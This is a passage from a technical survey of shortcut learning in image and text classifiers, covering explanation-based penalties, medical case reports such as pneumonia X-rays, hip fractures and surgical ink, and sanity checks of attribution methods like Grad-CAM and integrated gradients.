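The comparison is unfair to the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with it in small batches and kept them from trying many settings. The new penalty was only 0.02 better in F1 than leaving out the photographs with patches, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.012.

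A harder test was a version of MNIST in which each digit had its own colour in training and the test images had inverted colours. No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalized the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31.0 percent, which is better than the 10 percent expected from guessing but far below the accuracy on ordinary digits. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2 percent. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty did slightly better than contextual decomposition, with 99.0 against 97.2 percent.

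### Sugar beet leaves and the horse tag again

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues discovered a cue and then repaired the classifier. They photographed discs of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves on a nutrient gel, taking both colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. A network told healthy from infected leaves in the hyperspectral images with 99 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class.

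They found this suspiciously high for a difficult task, so they clustered the network's Grad-CAM heatmaps, much as SpRAy does. For infected leaves, the network was using the gel and ignoring the leaf, even where disease spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf. They applied the penalty to the gradients of a late layer instead of the pixels.

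The researchers had no images from outside the laboratory, so they edited the backgrounds of their test images. The table gives the balanced accuracy for hyperspectral images.

| Background of the test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Filled with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers hid the cue, because one fill reduced the ordinary network to guessing and the other did not. With colour photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour photograph does not record, so a penalty could not move a network trained on colour photographs to that evidence.

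Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horses of PASCAL VOC 2007, training a network on five of the classes. Its heatmaps showed that it had learned to rely on the copyright tag. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, as had the network of Lapuschkin and colleagues that ignored the tag, so pretraining does not by itself prevent a network from learning the tag. Schramowski and colleagues shrank the whole photograph instead of cropping its edges, which may have kept the tag visible. After training with a penalty, the heatmaps no longer marked the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent. Some loss is expected because some test photographs also have the tag. But if horses make up a fifth of the test photographs and a fifth of those have a tag, only 4 percent of all test photographs have one, so the penalty probably also suppressed some useful evidence.

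In a separate study with 106 people, a simulated program learned to classify simple patterns with perfect accuracy. Participants who saw its explanations settle on a wrong rule still trusted it less. Most users of a classifier know less about its task than these participants, who had been told the correct rule beforehand.

### When only the heatmaps improve

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six repair methods. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 78.9 to 98.8 percent, the same as a network trained without the decoy squares. The penalty needed only a few dozen annotated images, and masks that covered part of the square worked almost as well as complete ones.

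They also measured how much of an explanation fell on the square, using three explanation methods. The table gives the percentages for Decoy MNIST.

| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |

Each penalty almost eliminated the square from the type of explanation it acted on, and reduced it less in the others. Checking a repair with the method that guided it therefore makes the repair look better than it is. The accuracy suggests that LIME made the repair look worse than it was, because a network as accurate as one trained without squares can hardly be relying on them much.

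On skin photographs, the gradient penalty halved the share of the input gradient on the patches, from 33.2 to 16.6 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 88 percent. None of the six methods raised accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues counted the better explanations as a benefit, although the penalty directly minimizes the gradients on the patches. The most useful result on these photographs was that, with the patches penalized, the heatmaps highlighted dark corners in some images, a possible cue the researchers had not known about.

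They also supplied arbitrary masks unrelated to the cue. On Decoy MNIST, these raised the accuracy of contextual decomposition by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 points for correct masks, so its gains there cannot have come mainly from the information in the masks. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 points with correct ones.

### Gradients that are flat only at the training examples

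A zero gradient at a training image means that a tiny change to the cue would not affect the prediction, but a larger change still could. The squares in Decoy MNIST have only ten shades in training, so a network could in principle learn a function that is flat at each shade and jumps between them. Its gradient with respect to the square would be zero on every training image, yet it would still use the square to predict the digit. The network of Ross and colleagues did not do this, since its accuracy recovered, but more complex networks can come close.

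Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved for a simple model with one relevant and one irrelevant feature that a gradient penalty removes the dependence on the irrelevant feature only if the model is very smooth. Developers can force smoothness by keeping all parameters small, but that also makes the network less sensitive to relevant features. Heo and colleagues instead trained the network to give the right answer for the worst change to the marked pixels:

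loss(*x*) + *α* · max<sub>*ε*</sub> loss(*x* + *ε* · *m*)

where *m* is the mask and *ε* a change of limited size. Finding the worst change becomes difficult when many pixels are irrelevant, so they also combined this method with the gradient penalty. They tested everything on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy filled half the image and could be on either side. Ordinary training reached 15.1 percent, the gradient penalty 72.5, the worst-case method 67.6 and the combination 96.9.

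They reported accuracy on the skin photographs separately for each group. No malignant lesion has a patch, so the last column, calculated for this report, averages accuracy over the two groups where the patch doesn't help the classifier.

| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
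| Contextual decomposition penalty | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Worst-case method | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Worst-case method and gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The gradient penalty improved the results for benign lesions without a patch by 11 points, but the network missed many more cancers. It was no better at telling cancers from benign lesions without the patch. It had mostly become more likely to call a lesion benign, which could be worse than the original fault in a screening program. Only the combined method clearly beat ordinary training in the last column, by about 2 points.

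Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalized the largest gradient found within a set distance of each training image, varying only the marked pixels. A staircase function, which is flat between steps, would no longer escape the penalty if that distance reached the next step. One version calculates an upper bound on this gradient, which can guarantee that changing the marked pixels within the set distance has almost no effect on the output. The table gives the accuracy on the group of test images where the model did worst, such as benign lesions without a patch.

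| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Best earlier combination | Penalty with upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin photographs | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Sugar beet leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

For skin photographs, the lead over the earlier combination is well within the variation between runs, and a simpler version that samples random changes did better, with 78.2 percent. Ghitu and colleagues found that annotating a fifth of the training images was enough to reduce reliance on the cue. They reported no results with the upper bound for the larger networks they tested on film reviews and ImageNet photographs.

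These are among the strongest results for explanation penalties, but the researchers knew the cue in every dataset before training, as in the 2017 experiments.

### Changing the data instead

A developer who knows a cue well enough to mask it can often remove it from the training data. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that for known cues this is simpler and more effective than a penalty, and that penalizing wrong reasons does not necessarily lead a model to the right ones. Rieger and colleagues' skin experiment partly supports this, since leaving out the photographs with patches gave almost the same result as their penalty. But this removed about half of the benign examples, which might be too many to lose from a smaller collection.

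Schramowski and colleagues also tried adding counterexamples. For each image whose explanation marked an irrelevant part, they added copies with that part randomized and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with decoy squares, one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 percent, and three copies raised it to 85 percent, the same as the gradient penalty. This works for any classifier, including those without gradients. But it requires more annotation, and Friedrich and colleagues found it more sensitive to incomplete masks, because the copies then still contain part of the cue.

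*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) used a dataset with planted cues to compare penalties on explanations with changes to the training data based on human annotations. The penalties raised agreement with the annotations by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gain was clearest where the cue could be separated from the object, as with a tag in the corner of a photograph but not with the colour of a digit.

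## Case reports from medicine, photographs and text, 2017 to 2019

Most researchers who penalized wrong explanations knew the spurious cue in advance. Developers of classifiers for real tasks usually do not, so someone first has to notice a problem. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups reported how they had found such problems in models for photographs, medical images and plain-language questions. Some began with heatmaps or word scores. Others began with images from a second hospital or a more carefully chosen test set, and used attribution afterwards or not at all.

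### Doctors, nurses and Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, introduced the method of that name and used it on a classifier that told doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which turn a picture into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid whose values measure how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps of the last convolutional layer, because they represent larger patterns than the early layers but still preserve position. It has three steps:

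1. Compute the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of every feature map *A<sub>k</sub>*.
2. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each map, which gives the map one weight: *a<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A<sub>kij</sub>*.
3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero: *H<sub>ij</sub>* = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a<sub>k</sub>A<sub>kij</sub>*).

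Suppose three maps respond to faces, stethoscopes and beds, and their weights for "nurse" are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. A cell with a face value of 4 gets 2, and a cell with a stethoscope value of 3 gets 0.6. A cell with a bed value of 2 would get −0.8, but negative scores are set to zero. The heatmap is brightest on the face.

Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used networks with a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is fine enough to mark a face but not its details. The averaging in step 2 can also hide a cue that affects the score in only one place. If a pattern raises the score only in the bottom-left cell, its gradient is zero in the other 195 cells, so the average is 1/196 of the gradient in that corner.

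Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks of different accuracy, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 when they saw Grad-CAM combined with a finer gradient map, and by 1.00 when they saw the gradient map alone, so most of the preference did not depend on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's heatmaps agreed with occlusion, the sliding-square method, more closely than the other methods did, but the rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

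The researchers built the doctor-or-nurse classifier by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet with the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82 percent accuracy at test time. The heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctor images showed men and 93 percent of the nurse images showed women, so a rule based only on gender would be right 85.5 percent of the time on such images. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, kept the number per class the same and retrained the network. It then reached 90 percent on what they called a more balanced test set.

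The drop in accuracy came first, and the heatmaps suggested where to look. A highlighted face could also mean that the network was responding to surgical masks or caps, but the errors and the counts both point to gender. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the wording doesn't make clear whether the 82 and 90 percent refer to the same test images. Reporting accuracy separately for men and women in each job would have been a more direct check. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) returned to the task, treating heatmaps that highlighted the face or head as a sign of bias and those that highlighted clothing or a stethoscope as sound. It found that such explanations sometimes fail.

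### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

A medical classifier can look better than it is when it is tested on images from the same hospital as its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the AUC for telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

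| Training images | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images separately. A network that only recognized pneumonia would be unlikely to do so much better on the combined images than on either set. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so recognizing the hospital helps a great deal on the combined images.

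About 91 percent of the pneumonia images in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If each pneumonia image is paired with each image without pneumonia, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders 73 percent of the pairs correctly and ties another 25 percent. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 on the test images after outside reviewers had commented on their analysis.

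The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports that a second network, trained only to identify the hospital from the image, correctly identified 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. Only then did the researchers use heatmaps, which they made with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The method divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners were especially informative. In some images, the brightest spot on the heatmap was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

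These heatmaps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. They show traces of the hospital nearly everywhere in the image, so masking the tokens would not remove the cue. The traces could come from the scanner, the image processing or the file compression.

The best evidence that pneumonia networks use a patient's hospital to make predictions comes from an experiment without heatmaps. Zech and colleagues drew five collections of 20,000 patients each, half from each of two hospitals. In every collection, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

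| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals when the pneumonia rates differed more, whichever hospital had the higher rate. When the rates were equal, the networks no longer scored higher on those images than on Indiana's. The evidence that the cue also made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker. That collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the uncertainty ranges for the first and third rows overlap (0.55 to 0.73 and 0.65 to 0.82). In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score at Indiana. Its score of 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia, but it was no worse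 at this than the networks trained on a single hospital.

Different labelling may also explain part of the gap between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a radiologist's mention of pneumonia as a possibility was enough for a positive label, while the other two sources were stricter.

A classifier for a single hospital can also have this problem. A network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

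*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* described a possible remedy in 2020. A pneumonia network was trained so that its output did not reveal whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or from the back. On images from another hospital, this network did better than networks trained in the ordinary way or with earlier methods of handling such cues.

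### Hip fractures and surgical ink

Several of the same researchers looked for a wider range of cues in hip X-rays. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018; journal version April 2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used images from Mount Sinai together with information about the patient (such as age, weight and recent falls) and the hospital's procedures (such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent).

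Their classifiers could predict all 20 variables from the image better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 but fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. Data on hospital procedures alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this. The X-rays therefore contained many traces of variables correlated with fractures, and the fracture classifier may have used them.

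The researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired them with different sets of images without fractures. In the matched sets, they chose the images without fractures to resemble the fracture cases in age and gender, then in all patient variables, and finally in the hospital variables too.

| Images without fractures | AUC | Fractures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
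| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.53 | 74% | 63% |

The classifier still detected about three quarters of the fractures, but its false alarms rose until it was no better than guessing. It had been classifying patients who resembled fracture patients as having fractures. Matching patients on age and gender alone, two of the few variables that large public collections include, would not have revealed this.

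The result may not hold for every fracture detector. The researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized each with only ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the classifier had little other information to use. The researchers ran the same test on a network by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, which located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. This is reassuring, although the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, and those variables were more weakly linked to fractures.

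Whether the cue is harmful also depends on how people use the classifier. A program that works alone can gain from information about the patient and the urgency of the order, but a radiologist who already has that information may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image classifier's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

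In skin cancer diagnosis, the suspected cue was gentian violet, an ink used to mark skin for surgery and visible to anyone. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma network on three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe, and they wanted to explore the limits of such networks before doctors use them widely. According to Healio's medical news report *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, so the network gave more false alarms.

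A likely reason is that doctors mark the lesions they find suspicious, which would link ink with melanoma in the training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a similar risk for its own data, which include images with ink. The coloured patches in the ISIC collection could have the opposite effect and lead a network to miss cancers.

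### Questions answered from a few words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) started with attribution in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They examined three networks that answered questions about images, tables and paragraphs of text. They scored the words in each question with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

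Integrated gradients compares the input *x* with an uninformative baseline *x′*. For the image questions, the baseline was the same image with an empty question. The method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance covered:

*IG<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* d*α*

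Here *F* is the probability of the answer. The scores add up to its value for the input minus its value for the baseline, even where the probability peaks and the plain gradient is zero. If *F*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)², the gradient at *x* = 1 is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives the feature a score of 1, the full rise in *F*.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already found a suspicious cue with integrated gradients. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

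Mudrakarta and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in a network that answered questions about images with 61.1 percent accuracy. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very", but the scores showed that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were. Across many questions, words such as "what", "there" and "how" scored highly, and nouns often scored close to zero.

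The researchers then confirmed this by editing the questions:

- They replaced the subject of the question with an unrelated noun that consistently scored low, such as "tweet". Of the questions the network had answered correctly, 75.6 percent kept the same answer.
- They put phrases made of high-scoring words in front of the questions, such as "in not a lot of words". Three such phrases together lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 19 percent.
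- They did the same with three phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". Accuracy fell only to 46.9 percent.

The comparison between the two kinds of phrase shows that the word scores predicted which edits would do damage, but it rests on three hand-written phrases of each kind. The researchers also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network kept more than half of its accuracy. It kept 44 percent of its accuracy with no question at all, which makes the "color" result less striking.

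The table network, Neural Programmer, answers a question by choosing operations such as "first", which picks the top row. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose "first", and the scores showed that the word "gold" had triggered this. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank, a spurious cue like the horse tag. Accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent when the test tables were changed, for example by reordering rows. Adding four phrases made of trigger words to the questions lowered accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 percent, while adding phrases made of other words lowered it to 27.1 percent.

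### Whether the heatmap or the test came first

The table compares the case reports by what alerted the researchers and how they confirmed the cue.

| Study and task | Cue | First sign | What attribution added | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues, doctor or nurse | Face and hair, standing in for gender | Accuracy of 82% at test time | Pointed to the face | Gender counts; 90% after rebalancing |
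| Zech and colleagues, pneumonia | Hospital that took the X-ray | Lower scores at other hospitals | Regions that identify the hospital, in a separate network | Changed pneumonia rates at the two hospitals |
| Badgeley and colleagues, hip fracture | Patient and hospital variables | Earlier finding that networks recognize hospitals | None | Matched test sets; AUC from 0.77 to 0.53 |
| Winkler and colleagues, melanoma | Surgical ink | Planned check of the network's limits | Not needed to show the effect | Higher melanoma scores and more false alarms |
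| Mudrakarta and colleagues, questions about images | Generic question words | Word scores | Identified the words | Added phrases; accuracy from 61.1% to 19% |
| Mudrakarta and colleagues, questions about tables | Row order and generic words | Word scores | Identified the words that trigger operations | Altered tables; accuracy from 33.5% to 23% |

Researchers first found the shortcut through attribution only in the work on question answering, as they had with the horse photographs. In the doctor-or-nurse study, they used it to identify a cue after accuracy had already fallen. In the three medical studies, the evidence for the cue came from comparing scores on different sets of images. These few well-known reports are not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of shortcuts researchers found with attribution, but they are evidence against the idea that it was the standard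 way to find them.

Other researchers had found related weaknesses in question answering without using attribution. Agrawal and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks often settle on an answer after reading only a small part of the question. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to paragraphs, which fooled networks that answered questions about the paragraphs. Their method required no access to the inside of a network. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution to predict when such an attack works. Among 1,000 attacks on one network, 37 percent succeeded when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the network relied on, and 60 percent succeeded otherwise.

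The type of data partly explains why attribution led in text but not in medicine. Mudrakarta and colleagues assumed that most people know which words in a question matter, so an odd attribution score stands out. Few people can judge whether a bright region on a chest X-ray is medically relevant, and a scanner's traces may have no particular location. But hospitals often record which scanner took an image and when, so researchers can match or split the test set by those variables. The comparison is simpler still in medical records, where each input has a name. Badgeley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Agniel and colleagues, which found that the hospital's procedures around a test, such as when a doctor ordered it, could predict patients' deaths better than the biological measurements.

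Heatmaps in medical papers can also illustrate a result that other measurements establish. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) alters X-rays to remove signs of the patient's sex and uses a second network to check whether the sex is still detectable. For one image, the probability of "male" falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the alteration gets stronger, which shows that the alteration worked on that image. The accompanying Grad-CAM heatmaps show a bright spot in the lower lung that fades and shrinks, which suggests where the signs were. The colours are comparable only within each heatmap because the researchers scaled each one separately.

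External tests cannot expose a cue that every hospital shares. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who later worked on the hip fracture study, had pointed out in 2017 that many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show such a drain. A network that detects drains could score well at any hospital that treats its patients the same way, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A heatmap could reveal this problem when a second hospital's images would not, because a drain has a definite place in the image and a radiologist would recognize it. Sorting the test images by whether they show a drain would also expose the problem, but only if someone had thought to check for drains.

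## Tests of attribution methods where the right answer is known

A radiologist who sees a chest drain highlighted on a heatmap has to trust that the network relied on it. With most classifiers nobody can check this, because nobody knows the reason for the prediction independently of the heatmap. Researchers have therefore built tests where the right answer is known. They have erased what a network had learned to see whether its heatmaps changed, altered inputs in ways that could not affect the prediction, and planted cues to see whether a method, or a person using it, would find them.

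### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, working from the output layer towards the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They randomized their largest network, Inception trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. A heatmap that stays the same throughout cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network has learned.

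"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested attribution methods on networks trained with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the wrong labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy in training, but did no better than guessing on new images. Their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that produces cleaner heatmaps by setting negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps did not change even when all the weights were random, and neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heatmap by Grad-CAM's.

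Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results because both multiply by the pixel values.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient, trained | Gradient times value, trained | Gradient, random weights | Gradient times value, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Stroke | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Stroke | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Background | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

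The digit stands out in both heatmaps because a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is 0.78 if the signs are ignored and −1 if they are included. In the Inception experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, while the signed correlation dropped to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. The results looked very similar. The researchers traced the similarity to the structure of image networks by analysing a single-layer network that applies one small filter everywhere and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter positions gave a positive result. In an even area, either all of them do or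 none do, so every pixel gets the same gradient and only the edges stand out.

A heatmap that mostly traces edges is a poor guide to Clever Hans behaviour, because it would outline a horse or a copyright tag even if the network ignored that object.

### Objections to the randomization test

Later work found that whether a method passes depends on details of the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that every method they tried that doesn't modify the ordinary gradient calculation responded to randomization. For integrated gradients on Inception, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

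*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of task affects the results of sanity checks. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures with two objects and trained one network to label the first object and another to label the second. With these pictures, the heatmaps marked the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network, so plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed.

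Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a more fundamental objection. Five of the six inventors of LRP were among them, and LRP does poorly on the test. They pointed out that random noise does very well. The test commonly measures similarity with the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One factor in its formula is

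(2*σ<sub>AB</sub>* + *C*) / (*σ<sub>A</sub>*² + *σ<sub>B</sub>*² + *C*)

where *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are the variances of the two patches, *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that returned fresh random dots for every network would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good result.

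Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups with the same number of values feed a unit with random weights, and the values in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the larger values add up to a positive contribution, the smaller values' contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time.

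Skip connections copy values past a layer, so a network that has them can still produce similar output after that layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap hardly changed.

In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But this test depends on how the researchers hide a region, a problem Sokol and Flach also found with LIME's average-colour patches. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that blurred photographs are partly implausible inputs.

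They did not dispute that explanations should change when the network does. They advised using randomization as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about preserved lower layers cannot account for Guided Backprop's result in the 2018 experiment, where its heatmaps stayed the same after the lower layers had also been randomized.

Developers of new methods still use the randomization check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of its image network change a great deal when the weights are randomized, and cites this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, since a noisy method would also have passed.

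### Changes that should not affect an explanation

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared the heatmaps of two networks that give identical answers. The first classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The weights were the same, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 percent.

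For example, a unit might have a weight of 2 on a stroke pixel and 3 on a background pixel. In the first network the pixels are 1 and 0, so the unit's total is 2. In the second they are 0 and −1, which gives −3, and the adjusted constant of 5 brings the total back to 2. The gradients are 2 and 3 in both networks. Gradient times input gives 2 and 0 in the first network but 0 and −3 in the second, so the relevance moves from the digit to the background.

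Plain gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different heatmaps with a baseline of zeros and identical ones with a black image, whose value shifts along with the data. Even with the black image, the heatmaps differed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

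It is debatable whether this is a defect. Integrated gradients explains a prediction relative to a baseline, and a baseline of zero means something different when zero stands for white instead of black. The danger is that a developer may overlook the choice of baseline. With the usual encoding from 0 (black) to 1 (white), gradient times input gives a completely black tag no relevance, however much the classifier depends on it.

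Guided Backprop passes the input-shift test but fails the randomization test, so passing one is weak evidence of passing the other. A heatmap that did not depend on the network at all would also be unaffected by an input shift that does not change the network's output.

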